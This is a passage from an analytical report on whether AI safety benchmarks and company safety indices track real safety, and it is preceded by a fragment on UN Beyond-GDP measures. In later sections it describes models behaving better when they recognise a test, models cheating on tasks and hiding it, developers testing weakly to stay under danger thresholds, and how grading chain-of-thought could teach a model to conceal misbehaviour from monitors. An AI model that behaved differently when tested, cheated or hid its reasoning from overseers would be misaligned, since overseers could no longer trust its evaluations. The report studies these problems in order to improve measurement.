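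A country with an income of \$20,000 and a Gini index of .40 would score \$18,750 if the reference level were .36. The group would fix the reference at the global median in a base year, which makes the option suitable for tracking. A broader option would also lower a country's score if its health or environment were poor. Researchers have not yet worked out weights that reflect people's preferences for most of these additions.

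For tracking, the group recommends national dashboards, an annual UN report, starting in 2027, on every country's progress, and news coverage of the new measures alongside GDP. It also wants governments to use the dashboard in budget approval and accountability frameworks, and suggests performance frameworks with clear outcome targets. It expects comparisons between countries to create incentives for improvement. Like the accountability movement, it worries about information that nobody acts on, warning that statistical capacity without political commitment "produces unused data".

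The group's most consequential proposal may be to use the measures in allocating concessional finance, which is lending to poorer countries on easier terms than the market offers. Governments would gain from figures that look bad if lenders favour the countries in greatest need, and from figures that look good if lenders reward progress. Either way, a government's finance would depend partly on dashboards compiled by its own national statistical office.

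The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP recommends that countries document breaks in their series and changes of method, and that universities and civil society provide their own analysis where governments have a conflict of interest. These safeguards would help outsiders find errors, but the group doesn't propose reserving any indicators for tracking alone. Some of the data aren't ready for tracking either. Figures on intimate partner violence cover nearly 80 percent of countries, but only for 2018, and several other indicators arrive two to four years late.

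Governments have not yet decided how to use the measures. According to a paper circulated to member states in September 2026, the measures could over time help inform decisions about development finance (United Nations updates, 2026). Opinion was still divided over whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single composite. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia and are due to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

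## Whether AI safety benchmarks measure the goal of safety

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule meant to show how likely an AI system is to cause or permit harm. Many test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies and their customers use the scores to decide which models to release and buy, and people naturally take a high score to mean that a model is safe. This treats the score as a measure of a goal, so the score has to meet Land's requirements for social indicators: agreement on what needs improving, a clear direction of improvement, and a meaningful way to aggregate.

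### How a benchmark produces a score

A common kind of safety benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The tester sends the model a list of them, such as a request for help with stalking someone. A judge, often another language model, then decides whether each reply is a refusal. If $y_j$ is 1 when the model refuses request $j$ and 0 when it complies, the score on $n$ requests is

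$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j$$

A model that refuses 360 of 400 requests scores .90.

Some publishers combine several benchmarks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which Stanford University runs, tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It averages the five results into one number.

A refusal score measures harm only indirectly. A refusal prevents no harm if the user finds the same instructions elsewhere, and an answer that looks harmful may never hurt anyone. By Olson's test, refusals are more like the number of police officers than the crime rate, because people want them only for what they prevent. A higher score is therefore progress only to the extent that refusals reduce harm.

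### Agreement on what safety is

Researchers often disagree about what their benchmarks are supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, drawn from the proceedings of leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 48 percent of those definitions to be contested. Benchmarks of alignment, which test whether models behave as people intend, often had this problem. For example, the definition of "harmlessness" is contested because people disagree about what counts as harm.

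Only 53 percent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages cover benchmarks of every kind, including reasoning and computer programming, so they don't show how safety benchmarks compare with the rest. The coding also required judgement, and agreement between two reviewers who coded the same article was only moderate.

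Different definitions can lead to different rankings. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which ranked the models reliably enough to use. They checked whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge usually did, but within refusal, bias, and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A company choosing the less biased of two models might therefore pick a different one depending on which benchmark it used.

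Weak correlations don't show that any of these benchmarks is wrong, because two bias benchmarks, like two indices of child well-being, may measure different things. But a reader who knows only that a model "scored well on bias" can't tell which kind of bias the model avoids.

As with social indicators, people need to agree only on the goal that a benchmark measures. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help build a chemical weapon, so a benchmark of such requests meets this requirement fairly easily. People disagree much more about whether a chatbot should write sexual fiction for adults. If a benchmark includes both kinds of request, people need to agree on how a chatbot should handle each.

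### Why a higher score is not always better

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a refusal benchmark, but it is useless. The score improves as a crime rate does under a permanent curfew, by sacrificing other things that people want.

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and they measure it with separate benchmarks of safe requests that may look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Desai and colleagues found a strong tendency for models that refused more harmful requests to refuse more safe ones too. A rise in the score for refusing harmful requests alone could therefore mean that a model has become better at recognising harm, or only that it has become more cautious.

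A builder can put both into one score. Let $h$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $s$ the share of safe requests that it answers, and $w$ the weight on refusal:

$$C = wh + (1-w)s$$

The table compares three invented models.

| Model | $h$ | $s$ | $C$ with $w=.5$ | $C$ with $w=.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1 | 0 | .50 | .90 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 1 | .50 | .10 |
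| Usually tells them apart | .9 | .8 | .85 | .89 |

The model that can tell harmful requests from safe ones has the highest score by a wide margin when refusal and helpfulness are weighted equally, but it scores below a model that refuses everything when refusal has a weight of .9. A geometric average would prevent this, because the model that refuses everything would score zero, but it would also determine how much helpfulness can be traded for refusal. How many harmless questions a chatbot should turn away to stop one harmful answer is a value judgement, and the right number is probably different for a children's tutor than for a tool that chemists use.

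### Risks that benchmarks leave out or count equally

Even if everyone agreed on what a model should refuse, a benchmark could cover too few dangers to support a claim about safety in general. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, coding which risks each one tested, how it quantified them, and how it linked its results to the real world. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding. The paper describes its counts as indicative, not precise.

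They sorted the benchmarks by how well people already knew and understood the risks:

- 170, or 81 percent, tested known risks in predetermined ways, for example with a fixed list of attacks.
- 33 looked for new forms of a risk that people had anticipated.
- 5 covered problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety tests usually overlook, such as a model doing worse on data unlike its training data.
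- 2 looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

The imbalance is partly inevitable, since nobody can write a fixed test for a danger that nobody has imagined. But open-ended methods can find some of these dangers. Yu and colleagues cite researchers who let several models interact and saw harmful group behaviour that they had not set out to test. A high score on a fixed test is evidence that a model resists the dangers the test covers, but only 34 percent of the benchmarks explicitly stated which risks they left out. Also, 68 percent tested single exchanges, although a user may lead a model towards a harmful answer over a long conversation.

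Most benchmarks also count every failure equally. In 79 percent of them, the main or only result was a proportion, such as the share of replies that passed. A model that failed 2 tests in 100 by insulting the user would get the same score, .98, as one that failed 2 by explaining how to grow a dangerous virus.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those justified their scale, for example from earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. If someone adds up the levels on a scale from 1 to 5, five failures at level 1 count the same as one failure at level 5, which makes sense only if the worst kind of failure is five times as bad as the mildest.

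### Adjusting for how often people ask

Averages across kinds of harm also ignore how often each kind comes up. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real requests that fall into the category. If $r$ is the refusal rate and $p$ is that share, the expected frequency of unrefused harmful requests is

$$f = (1-r)\,p$$

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. The last column gives the results per million requests.

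| Kind of harm | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | .978 | .0005 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | .951 | .0014 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | .806 | .0079 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | .848 | .0593 | 9,000 |

This report recomputes the figures for violence and sexual content because the ones in the paper's main table don't follow from its formula. The table gives .0115 for violence and .0012 for sexual content, but applying the formula to the refusal rates and shares in the same rows gives about .0015 and .009. The appendix lists the two refusal rates the other way round, so they are probably swapped in the main table. With the appendix's rates, the results would be about 1,200 per million for violence and 11,500 for sexual content. Sexual content is the most frequent category either way.

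The expected frequencies differ by a factor of about 800 across the four categories, although the refusal rates all lie between about .8 and 1 and make the model look similarly safe in each. The average refusal rate, .896, does not reflect this difference.

The adjustment accounts for how often failures happen but not for how much harm each one does. If each of the model's failures on self-harm were 800 times as bad as a failure on sexual content, the two categories would do equal damage. Some people would think the self-harm failures far worse and others might not, so the adjustment needs a severity scale before anyone can use it to set priorities. The failure rates may also be wrong for ordinary use, because testers often write requests that are harder to handle than typical ones. WildChat's users may not resemble other chatbot users.

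To show how severity could enter the calculation, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a company in a year. They start from a failure rate of .6 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, when users try to trick it into reproducing protected text. They assume that 1 percent of requests are of this kind, that .2 percent of failures lead to legal action, that a medium-sized platform handles 3.65 million requests a year, and that damages average \$31,591:

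$$.006 \times .01 \times .002 \times 3{,}650{,}000 \times \$31{,}591 \approx \$14{,}000$$

The estimate of about \$10,000 is meant only as an order of magnitude. The 1 percent is a rough stand-in because it is the share of all attempts to trick a model, whatever the subject. The estimate measures the company's legal costs, not the harm to authors, most of whom never sue.

Whether the adjusted figure is the right measure depends on whose goal it serves. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers who describe suicide attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5 percent of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health ministry deciding where to act first should look at the burden, while a parent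 choosing between the chatbots should look at the quality of the replies, because the number of other children using a model does not change the risk to their own child.

### An audit of HarmBench

Averaging scores is easiest to defend when all the items reflect one attribute, as the questions on an anxiety test should. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests underlies the scores in HELM Safety, using a 2026 release with results for 81 models.

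Four of HELM Safety's five benchmarks could plausibly measure this tendency. On three of them, nearly every model passed nearly every item, with average pass rates of .92 to .94, so the results barely distinguished the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of .67. Stewart and colleagues could use 398 of its 400 items: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two language models had rated each reply on a five-point scale, and the audit counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the top rating.

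If refusal is one attribute, a single number for each model should be enough to predict which items it passes. One version of this idea is

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes item } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's tendency to refuse, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the item, and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates models. Stewart and colleagues fitted several versions to 80 percent of the responses and used them to predict the rest. They measured the errors by log-loss, which is lower when a version gives higher probabilities to what actually happened.

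| Version | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One number per model, formula above | .470 |
| One number per model, best version | .322 |
| Three numbers, one for each type of request | .258 |
| Seven numbers, one for each subject | .255 |

A log-loss of .322 corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 72 percent, and .258 to about 77 percent. The three-number version beat the best one-number version in all five random splits of the data. A model's willingness to answer one type of request is therefore an imperfect guide to its willingness to answer other types.

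Copyright items differed most. The tendency to refuse direct requests correlated .79 with the tendency to refuse requests in context, but only .45 with the tendency to refuse copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a song or a book depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and less on whether it recognises a request as harmful.

With the copyright items left out, two numbers per model still predicted better than one, but only slightly (a log-loss of .278 against .293). The evidence against a single score is therefore much stronger for HarmBench as a whole than for the 298 remaining items, for which one score may be a reasonable summary for some purposes.

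The other test compared developers. If the score measures only a tendency to refuse, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item, no matter who built them. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on their estimated tendency to refuse and found 13 items on which the two groups still differed. When they matched the models separately within each type of request, only one such item remained.

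An invented example shows how an average could produce this pattern. Model A refuses 90 percent of the direct and contextual requests but only 30 percent of the copyright ones. Model B refuses 75 percent of each type, so both score about .75 on HarmBench. If one developer's models resemble A and another's resemble B, models with equal totals will differ on many copyright items, even though those items are not unusual. Matching the models on copyright refusals alone would remove the difference.

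Stewart and colleagues do not treat this as proof. Matching within a type of request can hide real differences between developers, and models from one developer share training methods, so the 11 models are not independent cases. The scores also depend on HELM Safety's two judges, and HarmBench's original scoring method might give different results.

The audit's wider argument is about averages. HarmBench combines different behaviours into one score, and HELM Safety averages that score with others. Suppose two models score .93 on four of the five benchmarks, while one scores .50 on HarmBench and the other .80. With equal weights, their overall scores are .844 and .904, so a 30-point difference on the one benchmark that still separates the models becomes a 6-point difference overall. A buyer who cares about dangerous requests learns more from the separate results. To compare A and B, which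 tie on HarmBench, the buyer would need the results for each type of request. HELM Safety may not solve this soon, because the software behind it went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become better at tasks in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to calculate a general capability score for each of several dozen models, then correlated these scores with the models' safety scores. The correlation was .81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They warned of "safetywashing", in which companies present gains in capability as progress on safety.

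On some benchmarks, however, more capable models tended to score lower. Scores for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, had correlations of −.28 to −.43 with capability. Scores on a test of dangerous biological, chemical and computer-security knowledge, where a higher score means less knowledge, had correlations of −.81 to −.88, because more capable models have more knowledge, including about weapons.

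Those results describe models from 2024 or earlier. Desai and colleagues have since found something similar with a wider set of benchmarks, both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. The relation was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse on them.

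Their clearest case is BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks.

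Desai and colleagues also found that, across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. A model's rank on a refusal benchmark may therefore depend partly on whether the benchmark uses multiple choice or free text judged by another model.

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability. If more capable models give fewer false medical answers, their users are safer, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation matters when a developer attributes a better score to its safety work, because a larger model might have scored just as well without that work. BBQ has a more basic problem, since a rise in its accuracy score may not mean that bias has fallen.

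### The case for narrow benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a narrow benchmark is valid for a narrow claim. Stewart and colleagues grant that claims about particular behaviours in HarmBench can hold even if its total score doesn't measure a single attribute. Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, was much more closely related to other over-refusal benchmarks than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. This is some evidence that it measures over-refusal.

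SimpleSafetyTests, one of the three HELM Safety benchmarks that nearly every model passes, is a good example of a benchmark that supports a modest claim. According to AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, it consists of 100 blunt requests on subjects such as self-harm and violence. It no longer helps anyone choose between leading models, but a model that fails it has an obvious defect, so developers can use it as a minimum standard, like a brake test for cars.

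Suppose a model passes all 100 items on a safety benchmark, and the items are a random sample of blunt requests. If its true failure rate were 3 percent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score, since $.97^{100} \approx .05$. The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 3 percent, or nearly 30,000 failures in a million such requests. In practice the items are not a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater. The score also provides almost no evidence about how the model would handle carefully disguised requests.

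Composites can still be useful for making a particular decision. The Apgar score, which Desai and colleagues mention, rates newborn babies on five signs, including heart rate and breathing. The signs need not be correlated, because the score isn't supposed to measure a single attribute. Midwives and doctors find the total useful because it helps them judge whether the baby needs immediate help. An average of safety benchmarks could be useful in the same way if its builders stated which decision it was for and chose the components and weights to suit it. A bank that wants a chatbot for its customers might give fraud a large weight and leave out chemical weapons, while a government deciding whether a model is safe to release might do the opposite.

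## Whether AI safety scores can record change while developers aim at them

A benchmark that supports a narrow claim about a model today may not show whether models are safer than they were a year ago. To show that, the test items, the scoring and the way models respond to being tested must all stay comparable between the two dates. Keeping them comparable is difficult in any series of measurements, and harder when developers know the tests and want high scores on them.

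### What breaks a safety series

One cause is saturation, when nearly every model passes nearly every item, as on three of the HELM Safety benchmarks that Stewart and colleagues examined. Many of the failures that remain may be the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5 percent of safe replies and wrongly passes 5 percent of harmful ones. If $p$ is the true share of safe replies, the expected score is

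$$S = .95p + .05(1-p) = .05 + .9p$$

If a model's harmful replies fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, it is ten times safer on these requests, but its score rises only from .941 to .949. On a test of 400 items, that is a difference of about three items, which could easily be due to chance.

Test items can also leak into training data. If a model has learned the right replies to a share $c$ of the items and would pass the others at rate $p$, it scores $c + (1-c)p$. With $p = .7$ and 30 percent of the items leaked, the score is .79 instead of .70, although the model handles new requests no better than before. Outsiders can't correct for this without knowing $c$. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it graded adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported.

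Scores from different releases can stop being comparable when the publisher changes the test items or the model that judges the replies. HELM Safety's 2026 release still used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 as one of its two judges. Using the same judge makes scores easier to compare over time, but an old judge may be worse at detecting harm in newer models' replies, and the company that runs it may eventually withdraw it. The way models respond to being tested can also change. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models sometimes recognise a test and behave better when they do.

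### Grading companies on transparency

Two indices grade AI companies rather than models, and both have published several editions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model, such as how much computing power they used to train it. Each indicator is worth one point. The index measures openness rather than safety, although some indicators concern risks and safeguards. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which launched it, aimed both to track transparency over time and to promote responsible business practices, so the index was meant from the start to be both a tracker and a mild kind of target.

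| Edition | Companies | Average score | Indicators | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 | Researchers' searches |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 | Reports by all 14 companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Reports by 7 companies, searches for 6 |

The rise in 2024 was mostly real. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same indicators so that the two years could be compared. The eight developers graded in both years gained 19 points on average, so the rise was not just a result of adding more open companies. On average, companies also disclosed information relating to 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. The rise therefore did not come only from asking companies for reports, which could have turned up public information that the researchers had missed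 in 2023. Companies made the new disclosures while being graded, which is good evidence that they were responding to the index. The response was very uneven, however, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining 1.

Some points were too easy to earn under the original wording. A company could get one for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". For 2025 the researchers required a list of the capabilities that the company had specifically trained for, and they counted an evaluation as reproducible only if the company published its code and prompts. A point should now be better evidence of useful openness, which helps the index under the goal standard. But these revisions, together with the 55 new indicators, make the 2025 scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

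Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 "has deteriorated". Stanford University's announcement (2025) was more careful and asked readers to keep the change of criteria in mind. The headline average fell by 17 points, but the average for the six companies graded in all three editions fell by about 11, with losses ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 29 for Meta. The 2025 edition also added companies with low scores, such as xAI and Midjourney, with 14 points each.

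Cooperating with the graders can affect a company's score considerably. After Wan and colleagues sent out their first scores, companies clarified or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. Mistral sent a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. But of the six companies graded every time, the five that sent reports in both years still lost 12 points on average, so refusing to cooperate can't explain most of the six companies' decline.

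The remaining explanations for the fall are the harder indicators and real backsliding. Some of the backsliding is documented. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. To estimate how much of the fall was real, the researchers could compare companies on the nine unchanged indicators alone. But each indicator would then be worth 11 points out of 100, and there is no evidence that the nine are typical of the rest. Grading every company on both the old and the new list for one year would be more reliable, but would require another 1,300 judgements.

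A comparison group makes it easier to judge whether publishing grades changes what companies do. Bommasani and colleagues describe one from research on face recognition. An audit had found that three companies' systems were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two systems the first audit had not covered had gaps about as large as the original ones. The two groups of companies may have differed in other ways, but this is fairly strong evidence that a published measurement can change behaviour without a formal reward. The change may be small, however. The five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the 2025 index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

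### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index that measures safety more directly. For the latest edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on each company and graded it in six domains, including risk assessment and governance. The institute converts the letter grades into numbers, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0, and averages them across the domains. The table shows the seven companies graded in all three of the most recent editions. The figures come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

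| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average of the seven | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The summer 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous one and added two, on safety incidents and military use. The institute argues that keeping the indicators largely the same lets the index track how each company's practices change. This is a much better basis for comparison than the transparency index had in 2025. However, the scores also depend on the experts who grade the companies. The experts decide individually how much each indicator counts within a domain, not all of them grade every domain, and one of the seven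 was new in 2026. If five experts grade a domain and a new one grades every company a full letter lower than their predecessor did, each company loses 0.2 points in that domain. The average for the seven companies fell by 0.17 between the last two editions.

DeepSeek's scores are the hardest to accept as a record of change, because they imply that its practices improved greatly within six months and then nearly collapsed. In risk assessment, where the number of indicators stayed at six, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud both fell from a D to an F, and Z.ai fell from a D+ to an F. The companies may have tested their newer models less, or the panel may have become stricter about the same thin evidence. The institute could measure any shift in standards by asking the current panel to regrade some of the previous edition's evidence.

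A safety score can hide a real change. The institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) focused on this retreat. Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework, the document that sets out how a company will manage severe risks, rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−. The grades are compatible with the criticism because the reviewers also gave Anthropic credit for detailed definitions and outside reviews. But someone who followed only the grades would have concluded that both companies' commitments had strengthened.

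Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. A fall of 0.03 in OpenAI's score lowered its grade from C+ to C in the 2026 report's table of results, although the report's text still gives it a C+.

The evidence depends partly on the companies' cooperation. Five of the nine companies graded in 2026 returned the institute's survey, and xAI failed to return it for the first time. xAI's scores fell most in governance and information sharing. Unanswered questions would probably affect those domains most, since 16 of the survey's 35 or so questions concern whistleblowing policies and one of the information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the survey. Refusing to answer is a loss of openness, but it doesn't show that xAI's internal practices got worse.

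It isn't clear how far companies respond to this index. The Future of Life Institute gives each company a list of recommendations, which encourages them to treat the next edition as a target. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. But the institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so Meta might have published its framework without the index.

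The index also has the problems of the benchmarks it uses. HELM Safety is one of four sets of benchmark results that the experts consider under current harms. The institute acknowledges that benchmarks miss much real harm and advises readers to treat good scores as a minimum.

### Linking one test to the next

A publisher can replace a saturated test without losing the series if some models take both the old test and the new one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this idea to general capability. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can combine many benchmarks even though few models have taken all of them. Its formula has the same form as the earlier one for HarmBench, with a model's capability in place of its tendency to refuse and whole benchmarks in place of single items. An invented example with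 three models and two tests shows how the linking works.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not tested |
| Model 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Model 3 | not tested | 73% |

If both tests separate models equally sharply ($a = 1$ in that formula), a score of 50 percent means a model's capability equals the test's difficulty. A score of 88 percent means the model is 2 units above the difficulty, 73 percent means 1 unit above, and 27 percent means 1 unit below. Model 2 is therefore 2 units more capable than Model 1, and Model 3 is 2 units more capable than Model 2, even though Models 1 and 3 never took the same test. On the old test alone, progress would have seemed to slow, because Model 3 would have scored about 98 percent, only 10 points more than Model 2.

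This requires both tests to measure the same thing. Given the correlations Desai and colleagues found, that is a reasonable approximation for reasoning benchmarks but a poor one for many safety benchmarks. Suppose the old test measures refusal and the new one measures protection of private data. Model 2 might score 27 percent on the new test because it often reveals private data, but in the formula the low score would count as evidence that the new test is hard. The formula would then overrate any model that did well on the new test.

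No safety series seems to be as settled as Epoch's index. Narrow series, such as one on over-refusal, probably have the best prospects, because over-refusal benchmarks rank models in similar ways. Even a narrow series can become inaccurate if test items leak. If Model 2 had trained on the old test, its 88 percent would be too high, and so would the estimate for every later model linked through it.

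### When the result depends on how cheating is counted

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. The time horizon measures capability rather than safety, but it shows how a model's own cheating can affect a series of scores. In June 2026 METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

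If the previous model had a horizon of 10 hours (an invented figure), the same runs of the new model would show an increase of 13 percent under one scoring rule and at least 27-fold under another.

The estimates can differ so much because success usually declines slowly as tasks get longer. In a simplified version of the calculation, a model succeeds on a share $q$ of tasks that take a person $t$ hours, and each doubling of the length lowers the log-odds of success by $\beta$. Its time horizon is then

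$$h = t \cdot 2^{\,\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = .3$, a model might complete 40 percent of eight-hour tasks without cheating, pass another 30 percent by cheating and fail the rest. Counting the cheated runs as failures gives $q = .40$ and a horizon of about 3 hours. Excluding them gives $q = .57$ and 16 hours, and counting them as successes gives $q = .70$ and 57 hours.

Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieved by permitted means, but it treats a model that could have done the task honestly the same as one that couldn't. Leaving those runs out assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. To track change, testers need to use the same rule every time and report how often models cheated, so that readers can see whether a rise in scores came from more cheating.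 They also have to detect the cheating, and a model that learns to hide it better will appear to have become more capable.

Safety testers also have to decide whether a model passes if it refuses a dangerous request and writes in its reasoning that the request is probably a test.

### Where safety scores are targets

Developers aim at safety scores most directly in training, when they reward a model for refusing harmful requests, the same behaviour that a refusal benchmark measures. This can be as legitimate as teaching children to read before a reading test. It becomes a problem if the training requests are so similar to the test that the model learns little beyond the test's style of request. Training can also put much more pressure on a measure than any official could, because it repeatedly adjusts the model in whatever direction raises the reward. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody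 can tell in advance when pushing a measure further will start to harm the goal.

In company frameworks, the target is usually a threshold for dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards, so companies that want to avoid adding them have a reason to prefer a low score, unlike on a refusal benchmark. They can get one without falsifying anything, by testing the model less thoroughly. A model that could do 60 percent of the tasks with good tools and careful instructions might do only 40 percent without them, which would keep it below a 50 percent threshold. For this reason, the AI Safety Index grades how openly companies describe their efforts to draw out a model's full ability.

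These thresholds are mostly weak targets so far. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index had no published framework, and the other five rarely set quantitative thresholds. OpenAI's leaders could also override the company's safety advisory group. The institute wants companies to make their thresholds measurable. This would let outsiders check whether a company had kept its commitments, but it would also give the company more to gain from a test result just below the threshold. Measurable thresholds therefore need tests that the company doesn't control.

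The law has moved in a similar direction. The institute's experts could compare companies' practices with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with state legislation in California, New York and Illinois, some of it not yet in effect. Wan and colleagues note that policymakers in several jurisdictions now require companies to draft and disclose risk thresholds. This requirement does not set a benchmark score that companies must reach by law.

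### Keeping some measures out of training

Held-out tests are the closest equivalent in AI to the unrewarded audit tests used in education. An evaluator writes two sets of items of equal difficulty, publishes one and keeps the other private. If a model passes 92 percent of 400 public items and 80 percent of 400 private ones, the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Leaked items or training aimed at the public set are more likely. But each use of the private set risks exposing it, because a company that hosts its own model can record the requests it receives. Evaluators therefore need either an agreement that the company won't keep the items or train on them, or enough spare items to replace those it may have recorded.

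Outside evaluators have less stake in the result, but few are fully independent. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company has a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their external testers. OpenAI also said that external testing finished only after the model had been in broad use inside the company, so the tests couldn't guide the decision to begin that use. Government bodies are further removed from the companies' interests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of the institute's own tests of leading systems, mainly of their capabilities. An organisation that tests successive models can keep its methods consistent, and it gains nothing from a particular trend.

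OpenAI has described a way to make a model's answers the target of training while keeping its reasoning more useful as a tracker. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and monitors can search it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides this reasoning from the automated graders it uses in training, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. If the graders penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, a model could raise its reward by no longer mentioning it, and the share of runs with suspicious reasoning would fall even if the model still cheated as often.

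This protection is incomplete. The reward still depends on the answer, and the reasoning helps to produce the answer, so training can change how a model reasons even if no grader reads the reasoning. Monitoring also relies on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects what determines the model's behaviour, which one expert on the AI Safety Index panel rejected. Leaving the reasoning ungraded is still a sensible precaution, because it removes the most direct incentive to hide misbehaviour and the developer loses only a signal that training would have made less reliable.

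### One score or several

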